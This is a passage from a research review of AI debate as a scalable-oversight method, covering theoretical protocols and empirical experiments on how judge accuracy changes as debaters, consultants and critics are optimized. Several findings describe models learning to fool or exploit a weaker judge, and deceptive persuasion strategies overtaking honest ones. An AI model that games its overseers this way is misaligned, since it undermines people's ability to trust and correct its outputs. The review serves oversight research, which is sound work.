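Two of those three researchers, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, were lead authors on the 2026 protocol in which a critic picks a subclaim at random. That protocol handles the same class of problems as prover–estimator debate but requires much less of an honest critic.

The critic gives each subclaim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight across all subclaims is the fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues show equals ρ in the definition of stability. The critic picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one.

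These weights explain the one-in-four chance in the earlier example about papers. If the proposer lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting the claim, the claim is false only if the proposer misreported at least 17 of them. The critic can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. In a chain of ten necessary steps, each step needs a weight of 1, so the total is 10 and the chance falls to 10%.

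Over *d* levels, the critic catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of debates needed to catch it reliably grows roughly in proportion to ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, the minimum probability is the one in 64 mentioned earlier, even though three levels of 99 papers would contain 970,299 basic claims. With three levels of ten-step chains in which every step is necessary, ρᵈ is 1,000, which is also the number of basic claims, so sampling saves no work compared with checking every claim.

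The critic has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but its chances of winning don't depend on how strong the liar is. An honest proposer also wins against any critic, as long as it can answer all the subclaims at each level and keep ρ within the agreed limit. If it can't keep ρ within that limit, it can lose even when its answer is true.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can question but can't inspect. Reaching the right verdict with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions when each of the d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 95% reliability takes at least 58 questions. This lower bound applies even if the critic is honest and can see the whole argument, so giving the honest side more computing power would not reduce it.

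### Why the second debater may need more training

The guarantees for honest critics and honest estimators differ in an important way. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, one honest strategy works against every liar. In prover–estimator debate, every liar has an honest strategy that works against it, but a different liar may require a different one. Writing *B* for the honest strategy and *A* for the liar's, the two guarantees are

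∃*B* ∀*A* (*B* holds off *A*) and ∀*A* ∃*B* (*B* holds off *A*).

Rock-paper-scissors satisfies the second condition but not the first. Every move has a reply that beats it, but no single move beats all the others.

The difference matters in training because the opponent keeps changing. Suppose a dishonest prover hides its errors in statistics, and the estimator learns to give statistical claims lower probabilities. If the prover starts hiding errors in citations instead, the estimator's probabilities will be wrong until it adapts. In the meantime, training rewards the prover for the new trick.

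Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for every prover update, so that each prover update comes from debates against an estimator already close to its best reply. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The researchers don't say how many extra updates the estimator needs, but a developer could train it until its reward levels off before each prover update.

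The theory behind this advice does not provide a training method. The proof constructs the honest estimator by correcting its probabilities against the right answers, which a developer would not have. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the estimator may still do badly on some, whereas Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question. They expect training to be more stable with their protocol because the honest strategy doesn't have to keep up with the opponent.

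The unequal schedule has a drawback when the prover is the honest side, because the extra updates then go to a dishonest estimator. In theory this does no harm if the argument is stable, since the honest prover can beat an estimator of any size. But if a true answer depends on a long chain of necessary steps, the extra training could make the estimator better at casting doubt on it. Developers who follow the advice get better protection against false arguments but also more rejections of true but delicate ones.

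The schedule also doesn't work with self-play with shared weights, because every update to the estimator would change the prover too. The experimenter could include more estimator turns in each batch, but could not keep the prover fixed while the estimator adapts to it.

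## Does strengthening both sides equally help the judge?

If skill helps the honest debater more than the dishonest one, optimizing both equally should make the judge more accurate. Four research teams have tested this on texts that the judge can't read, and each found that judges did better with more persuasive debaters. The effect is much harder to find when the judge can see everything the debaters see.

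### A clear trend on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2024, using the QuALITY stories. In their main comparison, both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. The table gives judge accuracy on two-answer questions, where guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
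| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

The estimate for people comes from earlier readers of the hard QuALITY questions. For the model judge, a debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the story.

People's confidence was also a good guide to whether their verdicts were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which a person was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and people were right on 94% of those. Model judges were overconfident, so their confidence was a poorer guide.

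These figures show that a debate between strong debaters helps, but not that strengthening the debaters made the difference. The evidence for that comes from the tournament, where each of the 20 debaters argued against a copy of itself, so both sides always had the same model and optimization. The more persuasive debaters had a larger correct-side advantage, and the judge was more accurate when it read their debates. Strong debaters also raised accuracy when the judge was a different model from the one that had scored the candidate arguments.

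The trend combines the effects of model choice and optimization, though. The 20 debaters came from four language models, and the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than best-of-N or critique-and-refine did. Comparing GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4-Turbo tests whether better models produce more useful debates, not whether optimizing a given model does. Khan and colleagues also examined Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo separately with best-of-N alone, and accuracy still rose with win rate. But Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level. Those debaters matter most because they are the closest to the systems people will need to oversee.

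One likely reason for the trend is that stronger debaters showed the judge more of the story. Within a model family, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations and made quotations up less often. The judge can't read the story, so every genuine quotation gives it new information, whichever side supplies it.

Longer debates did not make model judges more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo judged about as well after one or two rounds as after six, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues suspect that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as the debate goes on. Being able to question the debaters between rounds made no difference to human judges' accuracy.

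Khan and colleagues call their results weak evidence that debate would bring out the truth under optimal play, and they name three limits. The debaters had more information than the judge but no advantage in reasoning. Their developers had trained them to be honest. They could also prove to the judge that a quotation was real, which isn't possible in many subjects. A scientific dispute may depend on a whole literature instead of one short story, and a model may have learned things that it can't support with a quotation.

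### Little or no trend on other tasks

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result holds more widely, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters can read an article that the judge cannot see, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five are closed tasks on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. These have no article, and the judge and debaters see the same question. The last task combines text and images.

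Both debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro using best-of-4. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but a judge who answers alone is a harder baseline to beat. The table compares debate with that baseline.

| Judge | Hidden article | Closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

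On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did even better when it could read the article itself. On the closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two mid-strength judges, because they think Gemma 7B is too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro gains nothing from debaters that are no more capable than it is.

To test whether stronger debaters help the judge, one study rated the persuasiveness of five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4. All five were more persuasive when defending correct answers. When the article was hidden from the judge, debaters with higher overall ratings had a slightly larger advantage on the correct side, and the judge was more accurate. On closed tasks, the ratings were closer together and judge accuracy hardly varied between debaters.

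Comparing Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4 is the cleanest test of strengthening both sides equally, because the model stays the same. Best-of-4 raised the debater's Elo rating but did not significantly change judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since researchers use best-of-N as a stand-in for training.

Several features of the experiment make the flat result weaker evidence. Best-of-4 is a much weaker selection than the best-of-16 that Khan and colleagues used, and the debater model, rather than the judge model, chose the best argument. The ratings came from debates with only opening statements. The judge for the main ratings, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was as capable as the strongest debater, so debaters could teach it little on closed tasks. However, ratings with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge looked broadly similar.

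The judges may also have been part of the problem. Developers train and select models largely to answer questions directly, so Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge relied on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

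Debate looked more useful when a debater could choose its own side. The debater chose the right answer for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images. The judge noticed wrong choices much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but was also somewhat more likely to reject right ones. That may be worthwhile for training, because a judge that approves errors teaches the model to repeat them. But this benefit comes from having an opponent, and the results don't show whether a stronger pair of debaters would increase it.

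### Training both debaters

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether accuracy also rises when both sides learn to win through self-play, again with QuALITY stories hidden from the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues first had to improve the judge, because an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with a consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant had any training. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, which made it more accurate and better calibrated. They kept this judge fixed while the debaters trained, and never showed it transcripts from these debaters beforehand.

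On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters before self-play (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The debaters' reward depended only on the judge's confidence, so they became more useful to the judge without anyone telling them which answers were right. Training consultants in the same way did not produce a similar gain.

The gain of four percentage points in judge accuracy is small compared with the large increase in persuasiveness. The trained debater's 82.5% win rate against its earlier version corresponds to a gap of about 270 Elo points. A rise in accuracy from 75% to 79%, for example, requires the correct side's advantage to grow by only about 39 Elo points. By this rough calculation, most of what the model learned made it better at defending right and wrong answers alike, and only a small part favoured the truth. Khan and colleagues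 also gained about four percentage points without changing the debaters, by taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts.

### What the opponent adds

In debate, unlike in ordinary consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, sees the two cases together, and may read replies. Arnesen and colleagues used two new forms of consultancy to separate the effects of these differences.

In ensembled consultancy, one consultant argues for each answer, the judge reads the two cases separately, and the researchers average the judge's two verdicts. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after reading the case for A, but a 30% chance after reading the case for B. A's average is 55%, so A wins. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's case.

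| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One case, for either answer (single consultancy) | 68% |
| Both cases, separately (ensembled consultancy) | 72% |
| Both cases, side by side (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

These figures are averages over models from different stages of training. Hearing both cases and comparing them directly accounts for 7 points of the 9-point difference between single consultancy and debate, and at most 2 points come from anything that requires an opponent.

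Replies seem to contribute very little even to those 2 points. The judge was just as accurate after debates with one speech per side, in which nobody could reply, as after debates with two. Some transcripts contain apparent refutations, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that these influenced verdicts. This fits poorly with the theory of Irving and colleagues, who expected debate to work because a debater can expose the other side's lies.

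Earlier, preliminary experiments by the same New York University team were less favourable to debate. Double consultancy was about as accurate, and accuracy rose with the debaters' skill by almost the same amount in both. Taken alone, these results would mean that the judge benefits from reading two well-argued cases and debating adds nothing.

The two sets of experiments varied skill in different ways, which probably explains much of the conflict. The preliminary work compared 16 debaters that differed in base model, the transcripts they had learned from, and best-of-N setting. Only one of the four base models had trained on its own wins and losses. A better base model writes a better case with or without an opponent, so both formats should improve. The later experiment followed a single model through training. Its debaters learned to persuade a judge who also read the opposing case, while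 its consultants learned to persuade a judge who read only the consultant's case, and only the debaters' training made the judge more accurate.

The preliminary debates also had one speech per side, so their transcripts looked just like those of double consultancy. The missing replies can't explain the conflict, though, because the later experiment found no benefit from a second speech. Most plausibly, an opponent matters more during training, where an unsupported claim loses to a better-supported one, than in the debate the judge finally reads. The evidence is a difference of 2 points and one flat trend, both from a single small model.

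In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on both sets of experiments, pointed to the lack of positive results on closed tasks and said that current models were not very good at judging or debating. He expected debate to need as much investment and human feedback as developers put into ordinary training. He also noted that a more accurate judge is only an intermediate goal, because debate is meant to train models that give more accurate answers.

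### Strategies evolved to persuade or to inform

If the aim is an accurate judge, researchers could reward debaters for that directly, at least on questions with known answers. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared this approach with rewarding persuasion. They left the model's weights alone and evolved the instructions that tell it how to argue:

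1. The researchers start with 35 short strategies in seven categories, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One of the deception strategies is simply "You lie".
2. The strategies meet in a Swiss tournament on QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge.
3. In each category, the lower-rated half drops out, and a language model writes new variants of the survivors.
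4. After 20 generations, the researchers test the 15 highest-rated strategies on new questions.

In the persuasion version, a strategy gains rating points by winning debates. In the truth version, two strategies form a team that gains points when the judge picks the right answer. Everything else about the debates stays the same.

Reedi and colleagues ran both versions with three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and with sets of 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions. They measured the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the questions used for evolution minus accuracy on new ones. Persuasion gave the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 combinations, by up to 13.9 percentage points. The benefit was most consistent for the smallest model. With the middle-sized model and 100 questions, the truth version did slightly better.

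A smaller gap between scores on old and new questions doesn't necessarily mean a better judge. If one method scores 90% on the old questions and 70% on new ones, and another scores 72% and 70%, the gaps are 20 points and 2 points, but both methods are equally good on new questions. Much of the result follows this pattern, with the truth version usually scoring higher on the questions it had evolved on and the persuasion version often matching or beating it on new ones. Many of the tests were also tiny. In a test with three questions, one odd question can change accuracy by 33 points.

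Strategies with higher persuasion ratings also led to more accurate verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run of the smallest model. That agrees with the 2024 experiments, but the figure probably makes the method look better than it is. It covers all seven categories, including one that the researchers deliberately kept bad by discarding its best strategies. Such poor debaters widen the range of ratings, which tends to raise the correlation. The dishonest side also had a harder task than in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, because the wrong answer was whichever option came next in the dataset rather than the most tempting one.

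In one run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. This is a reason for caution about selecting for persuasion over a long period. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone and suggest also rewarding truth where answers are available.

### When a debate helps at all

Two 2026 studies looked at debates with nothing hidden from the judge. Neither used best-of-N or training to strengthen the debaters, so they can't show how the judge's performance changes as debaters get stronger. They do show what has to be in place before a stronger debater could help the judge.

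Elasky and colleagues used difficult programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. The critic could agree with the proposer, and the judge was a weaker model. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows the gain over open consultancy.

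| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in every pairing, so a gap in ability alone doesn't explain who benefited. Two other factors separated the successes from the failures.

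For debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Where debate failed, the critic and the unaided judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had nothing to teach the judge. All of the models, including those in the failed pairings, were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that doesn't guarantee that a critic is better at checking than the judge.

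The judge also has to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% of the time when it saw only the solution, but 16% of the time when it could also read a critic's opening. It then summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

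When debate worked, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and further replies changed few verdicts, much as Arnesen and colleagues found on a very different task. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one condition alone would be enough.

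These conditions suggest why optimizing both sides equally might not help the judge. Selecting the critic's most persuasive message does not improve the critic's knowledge of whether the solution is right. If the critic can't judge solutions better than the judge can, or the judge accepts criticism without checking it, a more convincing critic may just lead the judge to share its mistakes. Elasky and colleagues caution that their conditions don't apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

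In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned sides to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The copies debated statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, so the researchers could see how many changed their minds and in which direction.

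| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

People who read a consultancy instead went from 51% to 49%. The improvement after a debate is encouraging because nobody had hidden a text from these judges, but the debate group happened to start below chance, so guessing again at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Two other groups, which started near chance, read a debate before discussing it with others. They rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither gain was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

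Carro and colleagues think the models gained less because they had already learned most of the facts in training. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, no judge could know the answer in advance, so a debate could help much more. On this view, debate works best when it gives a judge missing information, and less well when it has to overturn a belief.

That can't be the whole explanation, because some judges barely changed even when they started with an accuracy of around 50%. The researchers lowered the model judges' starting accuracy to that level by telling them to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 10 points from the debates and GPT-4o gained 7, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. The instructions told judges both to keep their assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so some models may have kept their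 views because they were told to. Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, could answer many of the questions correctly beforehand, but its accuracy was no better than chance after it read two confident arguments.

### Does the trend need hidden information?

A debate can help a judge who has all the information. The clearest evidence comes from the successful pairings in Elasky and colleagues' study, with more tentative evidence from the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study. So far, the evidence on whether debate helps more as both sides get stronger comes from experiments that hid the text from the judge, and three of the four teams relied entirely on one dataset, QuALITY.

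When the judge can't see the text, optimizing debaters can easily help, because stronger debaters reveal more of it. Stronger debaters have to improve the judge's reasoning if the judge can see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier reading experiments, debate's advantage shrank once the judge could see the passage.

Later experiments without hidden text fit this account. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues found in 2026 that adding a critic improved accuracy, but that optimizing the critic through self-play added little. In their own 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained both a proposer and a critic on mathematics. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held steady for much longer than when they trained a proposer without a critic. So training both sides helped by keeping the judge from getting worse, but did not make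 it better. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge.

The 2026 training runs produced a result missing in 2024: the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, although its reward never depended on the correct answers. A judge that merely stays reliable can therefore be enough to train a more accurate model. For that purpose, the rising trend on QuALITY may matter less than whether the judge stays reliable during long training.

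This evidence doesn't prove that the trend depends on hidden information. The closed-task experiments from 2024 could have missed a modest effect because they used weak selection and, for the main ratings, a judge as capable as the best debater. A direct test would use one set of debaters, ranging from unoptimized to heavily trained, and have the same weaker judge read their debates with and without the story. If accuracy rose with persuasiveness only when the story was hidden, the likely cause would be better access to the text. If it rose in both cases, stronger debaters would also be helping the judge reason.

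## What happens when one side is optimized more than the other

Almost everything known about optimized debaters comes from debates between equally matched opponents. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy as the judge's success rate when a debater argues against a copy of itself, and Reedi and colleagues use the same definition. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues kept the debater the same and changed only the judge. None of these accuracy figures measure what happens when the dishonest side is stronger than the honest one.

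Only one study, from 2023, plots accuracy against the gap in strength between the two sides. A second study reports enough win rates to work out part of the answer. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from consultancy, experiments that strengthen the proposer or the critic, and debates in which the debaters are stronger than the judge.

### How far a rating gap moves the judge

For its 2023 study, Anthropic made debaters from Claude 2 by combining different amounts of reinforcement learning with different best-of-N settings. The strongest had 50 steps of reinforcement learning and picked the best of 16 drafts. The debates were about hidden QuALITY stories and had only opening statements. Anthropic trained on 1,586 questions and kept another 500 for testing.

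When the judge trained alongside the debaters, it learned to predict the correct answer from the question and the two statements. Anthropic also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without any statements. The table gives both judges' accuracy on the test questions, with debaters of equal strength.

| Judge's training | With debate | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
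| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge did not improve, so the other judge probably improved by getting better at using the arguments rather than by learning what correct answers tend to look like.

Anthropic had hoped that accuracy would also rise as both debaters became stronger, especially with the most trained judge, but saw no strong effect. It suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough. Four later teams did find such a trend, which makes this study an exception among the experiments with hidden texts.

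Inequality between the debaters had a much clearer effect. Anthropic found that judge accuracy depended heavily on the difference between the honest and dishonest debaters' Elo ratings.

Judge accuracy here is the honest side's win rate, so it inevitably depends in part on the debaters' relative skill. By the rating formula, an accuracy of 73.1% between equally rated debaters means that defending the correct answer is worth about 174 points. A dishonest debater rated 174 points higher would therefore reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%. For the trained judge, the required lead is about 217 points. Leads of this size are realistic, because about 200 points separated GPT-4-Turbo from GPT-3.5-Turbo in the tournament run by Khan and colleagues when both used best-of-16.

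Anthropic reports that the most trained judge coped notably better with unequal debaters. It doesn't explain why, but the way it trained the judge suggests a reason. Both statements in a training debate came from the same debater, and sometimes the more convincing statement defended the wrong answer. Training corrected the judge whenever it sided with such a statement. The judge could therefore learn to give more weight to signs of a correct answer, such as a quotation that directly settles the question, and less to signs of a skilled writer, such as a confident tone. A dishonest debater would then gain less from its extra skill.

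However, Anthropic's measure can't confirm this. It is the area under the curve of accuracy against the rating gap, and that area grows if the judge simply becomes more accurate at every gap. The next table shows two ways the judge could have changed. The percentages are calculated from the rating formula and are not Anthropic's results.

| Honest side's rating lead | Untrained judge | Trained judge, equally sensitive to the gap | Trained judge, half as sensitive |
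|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | 46% | 52% | 66% |
| 0 | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| +200 | 90% | 92% | 86% |

Both versions of the trained judge have a larger area under the curve than the untrained judge. Only the version in the last column has learned to discount persuasive skill. The evidence is that it does slightly worse when the honest side is the stronger debater.

### Giving one side more drafts

Khan and colleagues' tournament also included unequal debates, several of them between copies of one model that chose from different numbers of drafts. The published win rates average over both assignments of sides, so we can use them to calculate how much the judge's accuracy changed when the stronger debater switched sides, but not how often the judge was right.

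Let *A*₁ be judge accuracy when the stronger debater defends the correct answers, and *A*₂ when it defends the incorrect ones. Its win rates in the two runs are *A*₁ and 1 − *A*₂. If these average to *w*, then

*A*₁ − *A*₂ = 2*w* − 1.

The table applies this to some of the matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Debater | Drafts per argument | Win rate of the side with more drafts | Difference in judge accuracy |
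|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77.4% | 55 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62.1% | 24 points |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 59.9% | 20 points |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 55.6% | 11 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53.4% | 7 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 8 | 50.9% | 2 points |

In the match with the largest difference, the judge was 55 points more accurate when the honest side had the 16 drafts than when the dishonest side had them. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, it was at most 45% when the dishonest side had the drafts, which is worse than tossing a coin. With a margin of error of about 7 points, that limit could be slightly above 50%, but accuracy would only reach it if the judge made no mistakes when the honest side had the drafts.

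The same fourfold advantage mattered less when the side with fewer drafts already had four or eight, as expected from the diminishing returns of best-of-N. For GPT-4-Turbo, the differences are within the margin of error. The tournament didn't match GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts against GPT-4-Turbo with one, so it can't show whether a better model is less affected by a large difference in the number of drafts.

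GPT-4-Turbo both scored the drafts and judged the debates, so part of the 55-point difference comes from fitting arguments to that judge. The difference was 46 points when Claude 2.1 judged the same debates and 29 when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The smaller figure doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-3.5-Turbo was harder to persuade, since random errors also shrink such differences.

These calculations give the difference in accuracy between two unequal debates, but not the accuracy of either. If accuracy was 65% with one draft each, giving the honest side 16 drafts might have raised it to 95%, and giving the dishonest side 16 might have lowered it to 40%. The two accuracies could also have been 85% and 30%, which differ by the same 55 points. Optimization helps the honest side more in the first case and the dishonest side more in the second.

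### When there is no opponent at all

Consultancy is the extreme case of this imbalance, because only one side argues. Khan and colleagues found that optimizing consultants made the judge less accurate, while optimizing both debaters made the judge more accurate. The trends were still opposite when the comparison included only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-N.

Accuracy fell because the consultants with wrong answers gained more. Let *c* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from a consultant and *i* the share of wrong answers it accepts. If half the answers are right, judge accuracy is

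½(*c* + 1 − *i*).

Accuracy therefore falls whenever *i* rises by more than *c*. With best-of-16 consultants, the model judge's accuracy was 54%, so it accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

The models' earlier training left more room for improvement on wrong answers. Khan and colleagues also suggest that optimization may let a consultant discover deceptive approaches. The lack of an opponent matters too, because nobody can quote the passage that the consultant left out.

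Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and in 74% of those cases they had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. They often asked for contrary evidence, but an honest consultant has none to give and a dishonest one may hide it, so their replies can be similar. Questions still helped somewhat. When a model asked them, consultancy became more accurate over additional rounds as dishonest consultants became somewhat less persuasive. Taking a majority of several verdicts improved accuracy in debates but slightly reduced it in consultancies.

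Elasky and colleagues' objection to forced advocacy also applies here. Ordinary consultancy makes the consultant defend wrong answers half the time, so it exaggerates the harm from optimization.

One-sided optimization is still a problem despite the objection. In the earlier invented example, a single draft persuades the judge 60% of the time for a right answer and 5% of the time for a wrong one. For this example, the table shows what happens if the consultant is right half the time, as in ordinary consultancy, and if it chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time.

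| Drafts | Wrong answers the judge rejects | Accuracy, half of answers right | Accuracy, 90% of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 78% | 64% |
| 4 | 81% | 89% | 96% |
| 16 | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 64 | 4% | 52% | 90% |

With 64 drafts, the judge approves nearly everything, so the 90% in the last column is the consultant's own accuracy. Elasky and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments. When a proposer argued freely for its own answer, judges became more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

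Forced advocacy can also make consultancy look safer than it is, because consultants assigned the wrong answer sometimes concede. Consultancies with wrong answers are the half of the experiment relevant to deception.

### A stronger proposer or a stronger critic

The most detailed experiment with unequal budgets is Arcadia Alignment's 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, which optimizes the proposer and the critic independently. It covers 28 questions in three domains: competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The researchers chose questions that the main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts. The procedure works like a tree whose branches the program evaluates from the tips inwards:

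1. As described earlier, the debater writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and, in the longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each branch and answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
3. For each critique, the program favours the rebuttals that lead to the highest scores.
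4. For each solution, it favours the critiques that lead to the lowest scores, and calculates the score the solution would get on average.
5. It then favours the solutions with the highest averages and checks how often they are correct.

The program uses the best-of-N formula given earlier, with a separate number for each role that sets how strongly it selects. The researchers can therefore pair a best-of-20 proposer with an unoptimized critic, or try any other combination, without generating new text.

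Optimizing only the proposer, with no critic, had different effects on different tasks. On the puzzles, proposer accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming questions, the judge approved more solutions but fewer of them were correct, so selection found solutions that fooled the judge. Adding an unoptimized critic reversed most of this effect and also helped with the Lean proofs. An unoptimized rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean.

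The critic did more than add text for the judge to read. When the researchers gave the proposer a reasoning budget as long as the longest complete debate, debate still did better on programming and puzzles, although extra reasoning worked better for Lean.

In this experiment, once the proposer was optimized, optimizing the critic too made almost no difference in any of the three domains. If that result held generally, developers could train one side and leave the other alone.

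But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the critic. A weakly optimized critic hardly changes the ranking of the solutions, and a weakly optimized proposer has little room to benefit from a better ranking. The critic's effect should therefore be easiest to see when both are strongly optimized, but stronger selection also makes the estimates noisier. With rebuttals, the critic seemed to help slightly on programming when the proposer was highly optimized, but the margin of error included zero. Arcadia Alignment calls the question open.

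The unoptimized critic was also stronger than a single critique, because its effect on a solution is averaged over 50 critiques, which gives a much steadier score. A follow-up comment under the study found that averaging many critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest added little except on programming with rebuttals. So the comparison is between two ways of using 50 critiques and doesn't show that one critique would be enough.

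One programming question shows how selecting a different critique can change the judge's verdict. The question concerns a random walk on a tree with *N* arms of length *M*, and the proposed solution uses a wrong formula for the average number of moves needed to visit every point. Two critiques test the formula on the case *N* = 2, *M* = 1, which is three points in a row with the walk starting in the middle. The formula gives 6. One critique also gets 6 and calls the match accidental, and the judge still gives the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The other gets 4 and calls the formula wrong, and the judge gives the solution a 0% chance.

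Arcadia Alignment presents the winning critique as a successful counterexample, but the critique's calculation is wrong too. The walk reaches one end in a single move and then needs four more on average to reach the other, so the true answer is 5. The critique was right that the formula fails in this case, but its reason was wrong. Selection favoured it because of its effect on the judge, and an equally confident miscalculation could have led the judge to reject a correct solution.

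### Unequal roles are not unequal honesty

Arcadia Alignment instructs the critic never to concede, so it attacks both correct and incorrect solutions. If 40% of the solutions are correct, the critic is the dishonest side in 40% of the debates and the honest side in the other 60%. Giving it more drafts therefore strengthens the dishonest side in some debates and the honest side in others, so these results are not a test of a strong dishonest side against a weak honest one.

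That could explain why optimizing the critic had so little effect. Suppose the judge gives a right solution a score of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.6. If a better critic lowers both scores by 0.2, the right solution still ranks first and the proposer's accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy improves only if the critic lowers the wrong solution's score more. An average effect of zero might therefore mean that the critic's benefit against wrong solutions is offset by the harm it does to right ones.

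Roles can also become unequal unintentionally, as in the 2026 training runs where Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's output.

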